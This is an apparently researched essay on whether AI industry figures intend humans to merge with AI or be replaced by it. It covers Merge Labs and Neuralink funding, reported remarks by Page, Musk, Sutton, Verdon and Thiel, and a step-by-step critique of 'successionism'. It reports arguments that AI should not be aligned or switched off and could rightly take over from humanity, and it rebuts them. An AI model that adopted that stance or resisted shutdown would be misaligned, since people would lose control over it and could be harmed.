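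In June 2026, Aleph made progress on imaging the brain through the skull when it published a detailed three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken with the skull intact. The image does not show what the person was thinking. Merge Labs' first device might have to sit under the skull, on the membrane that covers the brain. That would keep the company's promise to avoid implants in brain tissue, but it would still require surgery.

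### Who is paying

In January 2026, Merge Labs raised $252 million in its seed round, a start-up's first large sale of shares. The investors included OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, who made his fortune in video games. OpenAI did not disclose how much it invested. TechInformed cites reports that the round valued the company at roughly $850 million.

Neuralink is much larger. It raised $650 million in June 2025 at a $9 billion valuation, according to *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman’s brain computer interface startup Merge Labs*. *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman’s New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs* puts Neuralink's total funding at $1.3 billion.

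Among smaller companies, Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October 2026 to read the brain with ultrasound, without surgery, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*. A month earlier, the futurist Ray Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, whose planned interface involves snorting nanoparticles, Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*.

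These are small sums by the standards of the AI industry. Anthropic's contract to rent computing power from SpaceX costs almost as much every month as Neuralink has raised in total, and Merge Labs' seed round would pay for about six days of it. This gap counts against the idea that the AI boom is mainly about merging humans with AI. It does not prove that founders care little about merging, because a laboratory with a couple of dozen employees could not sensibly spend billions.

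OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that brain–computer interfaces will offer "a natural, human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI". This is an ordinary commercial reason, since a company that sells a chatbot gains if people can reach it more easily. The announcement does not mention conflict between species. Landymore's *Sam Altman Funding Biomedical Startup to Read Human Brain Using Sound Waves* reports that Altman has said he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond.

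Bowden (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*, calls the deal a "circular investment" because OpenAI was funding a start-up that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had co-founded. OpenAI says Altman's role at Merge Labs is personal. The investment could therefore be better evidence of his influence at OpenAI than of any aim the company holds.

### Whether the founders intend it

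Altman has been largely consistent across audiences, talking about merging to magazine readers, technologists and the general public for about ten years. Merge Labs gives job applicants the same mission that OpenAI announced publicly: to "bridge biological and artificial intelligence". Many people find the idea repellent, so it would be an odd thing to make up for publicity, though it may appeal to the engineers Merge Labs wants to hire.

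For both Altman and Musk, merging is at least partly a means of coping with superintelligence. They still intend it, as the insurer's board intends the job cuts that save it money. But if someone found another reliable way to keep people in charge of AI, both men would lose their main stated reason for merging. Blania would still have his, which is that such a device would widen people's experience of the world. He told Core Memory that this makes it "equally important as AGI itself."

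Musk's and Altman's personal spending gives weaker support to the view that they intend to merge humans with AI. By 2019 Musk had supplied about $100 million of Neuralink's first $158 million, which was around half a per cent of his fortune at the time, and he could hope to get it back many times over. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Altman would help found Merge Labs but not invest in it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

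Altman once put down money for a more extreme version of merging with AI. Torres mentions that Altman signed up with Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve people's brains so that someone could upload them later, and describes him as "already taking steps to become an AI himself". Altman is unlikely to have joined for profit, although Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, had backed Nectome. The deposit was $10,000 and refundable, so it is stronger evidence of sincere interest than of a willingness to make sacrifices.

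A company that wanted everyone to merge with AI would run the same first medical trials as one that cared only about paralysed patients, because regulators are very unlikely to allow brain surgery on healthy people for convenience. The companies' plans for after those trials are more informative. Contrary Research says that Neuralink intends to explore voluntary implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once the technology has proved safe. Norman says that restoring lost functions and adding new ones "live on a continuum", and Shapiro says the team is designing something they would want to use themselves.

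These plans would also make sense to a company that only wanted money, since healthy customers greatly outnumber paralysed ones. Even reaching the whole brain has a medical purpose, because conditions such as depression and addiction involve several brain areas.

The design test may eventually show more clearly what founders want. Merge Labs hopes to move its device outside the head eventually, which suggests that its founders want the connection with or without surgery. If Zheng and Meister are right, trials might show that healthy people communicate no faster through such a device than by talking. A founder who wanted only better communication, or only profit, would then have good reason to stop developing devices for healthy customers. A founder who kept funding that work would probably want to join brains to AI for its own sake.

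### Whether people could refuse

Everyone who has a Neuralink implant volunteered for it. Arbaugh hesitated at first but came to love the idea of being a cyborg. He told Vance his only worry was that his mother would suffer if something went wrong.

Competition could make later customers less free to refuse a brain implant. Suppose 100 analysts compete for 50 jobs, and each has an even chance. A company then offers a $50,000 implant that guarantees that anyone who has it will beat anyone who doesn't. If ten analysts buy it, they take ten of the jobs, and the other 90 compete for 40, so their chances fall to 44 per cent. Once 40 analysts have it, the other 60 compete for ten jobs, and their chances fall to 17 per cent. If all 100 buy it, they are back to an even chance, but each has paid $50,000 and had brain surgery, even though no one forced them to.

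The outcome is this bad only if the implant does nothing but help its owner outcompete other people. If it also made the analysts' work more valuable, employers might hire more of them or pay them better, and some might be glad they bought it.

Some supporters of merging make much the same argument as its critics. Torres quotes Kurzweil saying that people who choose not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented government coercion, and that people will probably need to fuse with machines to keep their grasp on the world. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We’re Not Ready For* (2026) observes that people usually describe the merge as both a contest and fate. Altman's essay does this too, saying that the process probably cannot be stopped and then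 calling for worldwide coordination.

There is currently no merger with AI that anyone could be forced into. A healthy office worker using Neuralink's implant would probably be slower than a colleague using a mouse. People can get help from AI on a phone, which they can replace in two years without surgery.

The pressure also depends on employers still needing people. In the fully automated economy that Mechanize wants, an implant wouldn't help anyone get a job because there would be no jobs. Workers are most likely to face this pressure if AI replaces some of them and the rest have to compete for the remaining work.

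Laws could prevent direct compulsion. In 2006, Wisconsin made it illegal to require anyone to have a microchip implanted. But such a law would not stop an employer from hiring applicants who had chosen to get an implant and got more done because of it. Outright bans are hard to enforce when breaking them brings a large advantage. Professional cyclists took banned drugs throughout the 1990s, often because they believed their rivals did.

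A founder could foresee all this without intending it. That would be harder to believe if the company's sales forecasts assumed that people would buy implants because they couldn't keep up without them, since its plan would then depend on that pressure.

Torres has nearly the opposite fear, that the rich will reserve merging for themselves and leave everyone else behind. Shapiro says he wants as many people as possible to be able to use the technology, and a company with investors has a strong incentive to sell it widely. Both fears could still come true, one after the other, if implants began as a luxury and later became necessary to earn a living.

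### Whether the merge has already begun

Torres agrees with Altman that the merge is under way, and thinks people should resist it. Torres argues that students who let chatbots do their thinking are building AI into their own minds, so suddenly losing it might be like "a serious if reversible form of brain damage". Torres also points to people who treat chatbots as friends or lovers, and to AI systems that work alongside employees and release hit songs.

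Some of Torres's figures are weaker than they look. Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to write an entire assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. A few well-known offenders could have produced that result. Torres also says that 72 per cent of American teenagers use AI for companionship, but the Common Sense Media survey found only that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion at least once.

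Andy Clark and David Chalmers make a respectable philosophical argument in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a tool can be part of someone's mind. They imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up addresses in a notebook he always carries. They argue that the notebook serves as his memory and so belongs to his mind. But Otto still decides where to go and finds his own way there. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay is more like someone who paid a classmate to write it, and nobody would say that the student had merged with the classmate.

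Some disabled writers have their own objection to such a loose use of the idea. The poet Jillian Weise, who has a computerized artificial leg, invented the word "tryborg" in a 2016 New York Times essay to describe non-disabled people who like to think of themselves as cyborgs but don't depend on a machine as she does. Her standard would include Arbaugh as a cyborg but not a student with a ChatGPT account.

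Torres admits that people have always joined themselves to technology, from stone tools to pacemakers, and objects only to technologies that would turn humans into something else. Homework and companionship apps don't do that. Torres's better argument is that each small step gets people used to the next one. This prediction is plausible, but Torres offers no evidence that people who rely on chatbots are more willing to have an implant.

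Torres ends the article by saying that Altman's best case is a future in which machines enslave most people and then eliminate them. In his essay, Altman describes the best case as a single team whose members care about everyone's well-being. Torres may be right that merging would still lead to humanity's replacement, but that would be a consequence Altman failed to foresee, not the one he said he wanted.

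## Statements that AI should succeed humanity

Altman and Musk both describe merging as a way for people to keep up with AI. A few people in and around the industry have instead argued that machines should take over from humanity, or that it would be no great loss if they did. The most powerful person critics place in this group is Google co-founder Larry Page. He stopped running Google's parent company in 2019, but he and Sergey Brin have kept a majority of the shareholder votes. Nearly everything the public knows about Page's opinion comes from other people's accounts.

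### Larry Page's argument with Musk

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes hearing Larry Page and Elon Musk argue about AI. Page maintained that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to a Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He thought that if people let digital minds go free, things would almost certainly turn out well. Musk kept asking how Page could be sure that they wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk a "speciesist", someone who looks down on a form of life because it is made of silicon.

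In Tegmark's account, Page is an optimist and doesn't say that human extinction would be acceptable. Page takes a harder line in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), where he asks why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence or even consciousness. According to Isaacson, when Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light, Page thought this was sentimental nonsense. Isaacson is Musk's biographer and spent two years following him around, so he probably heard the story mainly from Musk.

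Musk gave the harshest account of Page's view under oath in April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page replied this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", according to a Reuters report in Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). Musk added that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a speciesist. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes this as an often-told story.

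Musk described Page's views differently while they were still friends. The World (2015) published an extract from Ashlee Vance's biography in which Musk fears that Page "could produce something evil by accident". In that version, Page is so nice that he assumes machines will always do as people ask. That would be a mistake about engineering, whereas the later version gives Page unusual values, since he doesn't mind if machines kill everyone. Page could have held both views at different times. But in the later version Musk was recalling a conversation from about 11 years earlier, with someone who no longer spoke to him, and the story supported his claim that he had founded OpenAI as a charity to counter Google.

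The sources also disagree about the date. Isaacson places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a Business Insider report that puts it at his 44th birthday, in 2015. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, says Musk's testimony also concerned a meeting in 2015. The later year fits better with Tegmark's presence, since he took up AI safety only in 2014, and with Musk's claim that the insult led to OpenAI, which opened in December 2015. The two men may well have had similar arguments on several occasions, because Isaacson says Musk kept bringing the subject up.

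Page's very few public statements on the subject suggest that he does not want AI to replace humanity. In a 2014 TED interview, quoted by Fortune (2023), he called Musk's wish to go to Mars and "back up humanity" a "worthy goal". According to the New York Times' 2023 account of the party, Page predicted that humans would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would then compete for resources until the best won. Some of the winners might therefore be former humans.

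It is reasonably well established that Page saw digital life as a desirable next step and called Musk a speciesist, because the account comes from Tegmark, who had no quarrel with Page. Only Musk has said that Page would be content with human extinction.

### Sutton and Verdon

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, has openly argued for succession. He did much of the early work on reinforcement learning, and in 2025 he shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In *AI Succession*, a talk he recorded for a conference in Shanghai in 2023, he said that AI would inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of fearing it.

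*In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (Wright, 2026) traces the idea that AI should succeed humanity to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1987 of machines "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants". Sutton's talk drew on Moravec, who thought people should bow out gracefully once they had nothing more to contribute.

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, Sutton gave a four-step argument for his forecast of succession: nobody speaks for humanity as a whole or can decide for it, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He counted augmented humans among the possible successors, so his forecast covers merging as well.

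Even if all four steps are true, succession might not be good. The first describes a failure to coordinate, which people might regret and try to fix. Mechanize's founders left a similar gap in their case for full automation, but Sutton has tried harder to fill it. He told the Journal's essayist that AIs are like children, and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing.

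The essayist then asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA," Sutton said. He thought human extinction would be OK if people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Nobody knows how to check whether they are. The comparison with children also weakens his position, since few parents would be at peace with a child who planned to kill them. Parents also spend most of two decades trying to give a child decent values, which is close to what AI companies mean by alignment.

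Guillaume Verdon, a physicist formerly at Google, wrote under the name Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him in December 2023. He helped found effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology and markets to develop as fast as possible. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), he and a co-author known as bayeslord argue from physics that matter driven by a flow of energy tends to arrange itself into forms that capture and use more of it. They describe life, intelligence and capitalism as successive examples and say people should help the process along.

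They add that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. Business Insider quoted a blunter statement from an e/acc website, which professed "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure", although Verdon may not have written it. Having no allegiance to biology is different from wanting humans gone, since someone without that allegiance might still regret the loss of humanity.

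The physics gives no reason to prefer the outcome, either. A forest fire releases energy much faster than a forest does, but hardly anyone thinks this makes the fire better than the forest. Verdon's notes therefore depend on the value judgment that more intelligence using more energy is good, no matter who has that intelligence.

Beff Jezos has little direct economic power. His chip company, Extropic, announced a first funding round of $14.1 million in 2023. Marc Andreessen, a more powerful admirer whose venture capital firm has invested heavily in AI, lists him among the patron saints of techno-optimism in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). But the same manifesto says the planet has too few people and could easily support 50 billion, which fits poorly with wanting AI to succeed humanity. Wright describes Andreessen's ideal as humanity becoming the master of the cosmos. Andreessen rejects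 existential risk as a reason for caution, so his critics have better grounds for calling him reckless than for saying he wants humans to disappear.

### Peter Thiel's hesitation

In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel said "Uh", then said he didn't know and that the question contained many others. Douthat then asked more simply whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said yes. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, prints the whole exchange, but people often cite Thiel's hesitation without his final answer.

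Douthat had just mentioned people in AI who hoped for a successor species or a merger of mind and machine. Thiel may have hesitated because he was unsure whether "the human race" would include people changed almost beyond recognition by technology. He then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, and complained that a change of sex did not go nearly far enough.

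Thiel also said he would rather keep his body than have a computer program that simulates him. Torres, one of his fiercest critics, concludes that he does not seem to endorse replacing humanity with separate AIs. Most people could have answered Douthat without a pause, so Thiel's hesitation suggests that he isn't strongly attached to humanity in its present form, but it is poor evidence that he wants machines to replace humanity.

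### Musk's bootloader

Musk first used the word "bootloader" in a warning. In a tweet of 3 August 2014, cited in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped that people were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but said this was unfortunately looking more and more probable. In a 2018 conversation included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Elon Musk’s*, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "We are the biological bootloader for AI, effectively" and that the best case was to merge with it.

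In an October 2026 post reported by IBTimes UK, Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence a "great success condition", even if humanity did nothing else. Earlier that year, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from a long interview Musk gave that he "does not seem so concerned about whether humans survive". In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Mowshowitz took Musk to mean that he would be satisfied if the AIs were conscious and intelligent.

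Musk may have been describing the least he would count as success, much as a father can say his life will have been worthwhile if his children do well, without hoping to die early. He may also have had a commercial motive, since SpaceX wants to put data centres in orbit and a post about superintelligence spreading into space helps to advertise them. Both readings could be true, and neither implies that he wants humans gone.

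Musk himself rejected the bleaker interpretation two months later. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), a Chinese report on the first episode of a podcast by the magazine Tablet, he declined to reduce humanity to a bootloader. He argued that nobody has yet shown that digital superintelligence is reliable, while humans have survived on Earth for a long time, so a civilisation that kept humans would have a safety net. He gave this as a reason for having more children and settling other planets.

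That makes human survival useful as a backup, which is weaker than valuing it for its own sake, because a backup can become unnecessary once the main system has proved reliable. In the same podcast, Musk reportedly described the shared mission of Tesla, SpaceX and X as expanding the future reach of consciousness, without saying whose. In 2023 he had asked Isaacson how to make sure that "human consciousness survives". The omission of "human" could be due to translation or casual speech. But if he now cares about consciousness in general, his view is closer to Page's than it was at the party.

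Musk also told the podcast that some people would end up worshipping superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image* (2026) reports him saying that to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, "we are the gods", which is harder to reconcile with any wish for AI to succeed humanity.

Musk also appeared on Isaacson's new podcast, *The Builders*, in an interview that aired on 20 October. 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026) says that he recorded it on 6 August, two months before he wrote the bootloader post, so he could not have been explaining the post. He said it was hard to imagine people controlling digital intelligence a million times greater than their own, and compared this to chimpanzees giving orders to humans. He doubted that such an AI would bother to rule people, just as people mostly leave chimpanzees alone in the forest.

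虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), an edited Chinese version of the interview, also includes Musk's reason for building AI anyway. He argued that no individual can stop the global race, so he would rather take part and try to influence the result than watch. He wants AI to seek the truth and to be curious. He thinks a curious AI would find a human society spread over several planets far more interesting than an empty universe, and so would want to keep that society going.

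Musk's forecast that people will lose control doesn't show that he hopes they will. He told The Economist in July that humans were unlikely to be in charge in ten years, and did not dispute a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would destroy them. According to 赵颖, in *马斯克最新访谈*, he said he would still board a rocket with those odds of exploding, while trying to reduce them. He thought the most likely result was great abundance for everyone. Accepting the risk of destruction doesn't mean he wants it. But his comparison is flawed because a passenger chooses to board a rocket, while the other eight billion people exposed to the risk from AI did not choose to take it.

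His plan for keeping people safe is also weak. Chimpanzees are endangered largely because people hunted them and cleared their forests, even though people had no intention of ruling over them. Scientists are curious about chimpanzees and have kept them in laboratories. An AI that found humans interesting might preserve only a few thousand of them, or only detailed records about them.

### The case for succession, step by step

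Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the Vox writer Sigal Samuel, who defines successionists as people who see AI as "our rightful heir" and think it could become morally superior to humans. According to Samuel, they therefore consider it wrong to hold AI back, or even to align it with human values, although it might drive humans extinct.

1. What matters about a mind is what it experiences and does, whatever it is made of.
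2. AI could have better and richer lives than humans have.
3. Preferring humans just because they are human is a prejudice, like racism.
4. So people should let AI take over, even if humans die out.

Many philosophers accept something like the first step. If doctors replaced a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that did exactly the same job, it would be strange for the person's feelings to vanish at some particular neuron. This thought experiment shows at most that a silicon mind could be conscious, not that any AI system a company is likely to build would be.

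Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, objects that AI successors might not be conscious. He says consciousness might come with all sophisticated information processing or with only a small part of it, and doesn't claim to know which is right. If it comes with only a small part, an AI could outcompete humanity and fill the galaxy with machines that feel nothing. He thinks the disappearance of consciousness from the universe would be a loss, perhaps a total one.

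A successionist could answer with expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose AI successors would enjoy 1,000 times as much happiness as humanity if they were conscious, but there is only a 10 per cent chance that they would be. The expected happiness is 100 times the current level, which looks like a good bet. But there is also a 90 per cent chance that nobody will ever be happy again. People who wouldn't risk their own family on those odds have no obvious reason to risk everyone's.

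Alexander doubts the second step because he is unsure what competition would preserve. He says he could accept a future of AIs and cyborgs who make art, argue about philosophy and remember their human ancestors fondly, but he can also imagine an AI that turns the galaxy into paperclips. Some curiosity would survive in almost any successor, since even an AI that makes paperclips needs to understand physics. Music might not survive, because it may depend on accidents of the human brain that a designer concerned only with efficiency would remove. AIs might also not be separate individuals, which would make it unclear whose lives are supposed to be good.

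Competition selects for the ability to survive and spread, which is different from being happy, wise or kind. Page's reported remark that the best would win does not account for this difference. The Journal's essayist accuses people who are cheerful about human extinction of believing a version of "might makes right". The accusation is fair where they infer that a winner must deserve to win. Sutton's condition, that humanity really was holding the universe back, at least requires something besides victory.

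Even if AI lives were far better than human ones, it wouldn't follow that AI should replace humans. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, compares a world that gives all its resources to extremely happy digital minds with one that leaves 0.01 per cent for humans. Someone who simply adds up happiness would judge the second world about 99.99 per cent as good as the first, and in a rich enough future, humans might find it nearly as good as having everything. A successionist who rejects the second world would be ending humanity to increase total happiness by about 0.01 per cent.

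Alexander tests the third step by imagining that advanced aliens, who are conscious, clever and full of hopes, are on their way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would side with the humans. He compares this to Native Americans not wanting English colonists to wipe them out, and says it would be very strange to call that preference racist. He adds that people have rights to life, liberty and property, and that aliens who ignored those rights would be less superior than they thought.

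People originally used the accusation of speciesism to defend the weaker party. Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970, and Peter Singer used it to argue that an animal's suffering counts as much as an equal amount of human suffering. Under Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests, it would be wrong for people to torture a conscious machine for fun, and also for a machine to treat human deaths as unimportant. Someone who says human extinction is fine so long as AI survives is still favouring one group over another, with AI now the favoured group.

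The philosopher Bernard Williams went further in *The Human Prejudice*, arguing that loyalty to humanity needs no justification from a neutral viewpoint, because people have only a human one. Singer's followers reply that slave owners could have said the same about their own group. A successionist who won this dispute would still have to show, for the fourth step, that humans may not even defend themselves, a restriction that few moral theories impose on anyone.

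Alexander would be most willing to accept AI successors that didn't replace people by force. If people had fewer children over several centuries and left behind an AI civilisation they admired, it wouldn't be obvious that anyone's rights had been violated. But he thinks such successors won't appear by default, and that making them would take much the same work as making AI that people can trust. On that view, successionists and safety researchers should want the same research for quite a long time.

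### Torres's argument about becoming posthuman

Émile Torres, the philosopher who thinks that people should resist the merge, also objects to the word "successionism" as too narrow. Torres argues that journalists who look only for people who want separate AIs to displace humanity will miss those who want to become posthuman themselves, by uploading their minds or changing their bodies.

According to Torres, this second group plans for people to create or become a new posthuman species, which then replaces humanity. Torres calls this the "replacement view". Someone who wants posthumans but expects ordinary humans to live on beside them holds the "coexistence view".

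Torres thinks coexistence between humans and posthumans is totally implausible. In a world run by posthumans, Torres argues, ordinary humans would have no economic, scientific or political use, yet would keep consuming land, energy and materials that posthumans could use themselves. Torres asks why posthumans would tolerate this for long. The argument applies to the views of Sam Altman, who doesn't appear to be a successionist but wants to merge with AI, and Dario Amodei, who has written that uploaded minds might someday help humanity escape its physical limits, though he says they carry risks.

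Critics can deny that posthumans would get rid of humans, even if humans were useless to them. Societies support many people who produce nothing, including most of the very old, usually because others care about them. At least at first, posthumans would have parents, friends and children who had stayed human. Posthumans might also live under laws and property rights from before the change and have selfish reasons to keep them, since a posthuman who let the strong take what the weak owned would be in danger as soon as someone stronger came along.

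The resource argument is weak if posthumans can leave Earth, as most people who look forward to them expect. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If posthumans left one of them to ordinary humans, they would give up at most a hundred-billionth of the galaxy's stars.

Torres could reply that posthumans might not preserve humanity even if doing so took few resources. Sailors and the animals they brought wiped out the dodo within about a century and gained very little by it. If posthumans competed fiercely with one another, the generous ones might also lose ground. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen whether or not the posthumans began as humans. So coexistence would need institutions that protect people who have no bargaining power, and nobody has shown how to build them.

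Alexander's essay unexpectedly gives Torres some support. He doubts that people will merge with AI, because it would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it might no longer be theirs. He points out that surgeons could already implant swords in people's arms, but nobody wants one. In his view, rich enthusiasts who merged anyway would still be behind the AIs, only by slightly less. If he is right, anyone who helps to build superintelligence in the hope of merging with it may instead help AI replace humanity.

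Torres also has good grounds for arguing that an upload might be only a copy, in which case the original person dies. Torres quotes the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls the procedure a "very technologically sophisticated" form of suicide. If Pigliucci were right and everyone uploaded in the hope of living forever, humanity would end.

None of this means that supporters of coexistence intend replacement. Someone who would be relieved to see ordinary humans flourish in a posthuman world is not aiming at their extinction, even if extinction is the likely result. Torres recognises that a person can accept the first step and reject the second, but still calls Silicon Valley's worldview pro-extinctionist. Torres also says that Amodei would probably never admit in public that he thinks the species should die out. If a denial and an admission both support the charge, no statement by Amodei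 could count against it.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres developed the broader claim about Silicon Valley's beliefs with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they argue that seven overlapping ideologies drive the race to build AGI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward, in different ways, to technology transforming human life and spreading intelligence through space. Rationalism is a movement to improve reasoning, effective altruism tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism gives great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

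Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to improve the human stock. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres say that AGI's supporters have inherited a habit of ranking people by intelligence, and that they use the promise of utopia to excuse harm to people alive today. They recommend building AI for specific tasks, which engineers can test properly, instead of systems that are supposed to do everything.

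The thesis is partly right. Many of the movements share members, donors and online forums, and several founders of AI companies read the same few writers when they were young. The thesis also helps explain why some people tried to build AGI long before it looked profitable, which ordinary incentives don't explain well.

Critics object mostly to grouping these movements under one term. In a 2023 essay, James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh compared the idea to a conspiracy theory and pointed out that transhumanists include socialists and liberals who want everyone to share the benefits. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), similarly complains that the term lumps together people who disagree about very basic things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a Rationalist, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, while Verdon wants governments to keep out of the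 way. Because the term covers both men, it can't be used to predict what either would do with an AI company.

An origin in eugenics is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Several early eugenicists helped to found modern statistics, but a researcher can use a correlation coefficient without endorsing their politics. Gebru and Torres would need to show that the eugenic ranking of people still affects companies' decisions, such as whom they consult or whose complaints they ignore. Their criticism of how the industry treats low-paid data workers gives some evidence of this, but clothing companies also treat workers badly without holding any theory about posthumans.

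In a post included in Torres's October 2026 article, Torres defines TESCREAL as "just a name for the dominant, orthodox Silicon Valley worldview". This makes the thesis harder to test. If the word means whatever Silicon Valley mostly believes, Silicon Valley holds the view by definition, but that doesn't establish what its leaders believe about human survival.

### How many people want this

Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, has given the best-known estimate of how many people think AI should supplant humanity. He told the Journal's essayist that the number "is small", but that these people hold positions of great influence. He has heard them say, over dinner and at parties, that people with children can't think clearly about the subject because they have become too committed to the human species. He told Vox that he meets many AI workers who think it would be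 good to wipe people out, and that some consider it unethical to have babies.

Lanier's use of both "small" and "many" is consistent if he socializes widely. He gave no numbers or names, so his claim about influence is hard to check, and some of the people he spoke with may have been trying to shock him. In June 2025, Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in a San Francisco mansion called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind". Founders of AI companies reportedly attended, which suggests that the subject interests them, though people also go to such events to socialize.

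Surveys haven't settled how many AI researchers want AI to succeed humanity. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest study of its kind at the time. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But the survey gave extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome and did not ask whether anyone would welcome it, so successionists could not express their view. About 70 per cent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. People who thought AI had a right to take over would be less likely to want that, though some might support safety research so that a successor turned out well.

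### Whether these beliefs affect company decisions

The people who argue most plainly for succession, such as Sutton, Moravec and Verdon, have little control over large companies. Statements attributed to people who do have control are ambiguous, reported second-hand or mixed with hopes for a human future. Successionists could still influence companies as researchers, because a laboratory that depends on a few hundred highly skilled people needs to keep them happy. But nobody has identified a major product decision that a company made because its staff wanted AI to succeed humanity.

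Page had the best opportunity to act on this view. According to Isaacson, when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Page agreed to set up a safety council with Musk as a member. Someone who thought it wrong to restrain digital minds might be expected to refuse. But the council met only once, at SpaceX, and Musk decided it was worthless. Companies often let committees lapse, so the council's failure is weak evidence about Page's philosophy.

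Most builders say instead that they carry on because someone worse will build superintelligence if they don't. Wright calls this the most common answer and cites Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. The summary of Isaacson's conversation with the economist Russ Roberts, in the Hoover Institution's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026), says that the builders feel trapped in a race none of them can pause. Wright replies that the race argument assumes superintelligence is inevitable, and thinks that transhumanist ideas made this assumption seem natural. Both accounts could be right, because people may have started the race out of a belief about destiny and may now stay in it for fear of losing.

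The explanations imply different reactions to a slowdown that binds everyone. A founder who feels trapped should welcome one, while a successionist should resist any delay meant to keep humans in control. In September 2026, Altman and Musk both endorsed Amodei's call for the leading laboratories to slow down. But the endorsements did not oblige anyone to slow down, and companies that are already ahead may like rules that preserve their lead.

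On 30 November 2026, The Next Web reported, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further by proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. No successionist could sincerely agree to that, because successionists want humans to hand over control.

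The promise is also a stronger commitment than Altman made in 2017, when he thought the merge probably could not be stopped. He and Brockman didn't say who would decide that human control was at risk, and OpenAI gives up nothing by making the promise until a limit stops it from doing something it wants to do. The promise would be tested if OpenAI had a model ready to exceed a limit but could not show that it was safe, and a competitor released one anyway.

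## What prospectuses, internal plans and court records show

Altman and Brockman made their promise in public and risked nothing by making it. Documents that companies write for readers who could sue them, or only for colleagues, can be better evidence of what a company is trying to do.

A prospectus is useful evidence because false statements in it carry legal risk. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in the filing without proving that it meant to deceive them. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they checked the facts with reasonable care. A founder who exaggerates on a podcast runs much less risk. Internal plans and private messages are useful because their writers didn't expect outsiders to read them, so they had less reason to try to please the public.

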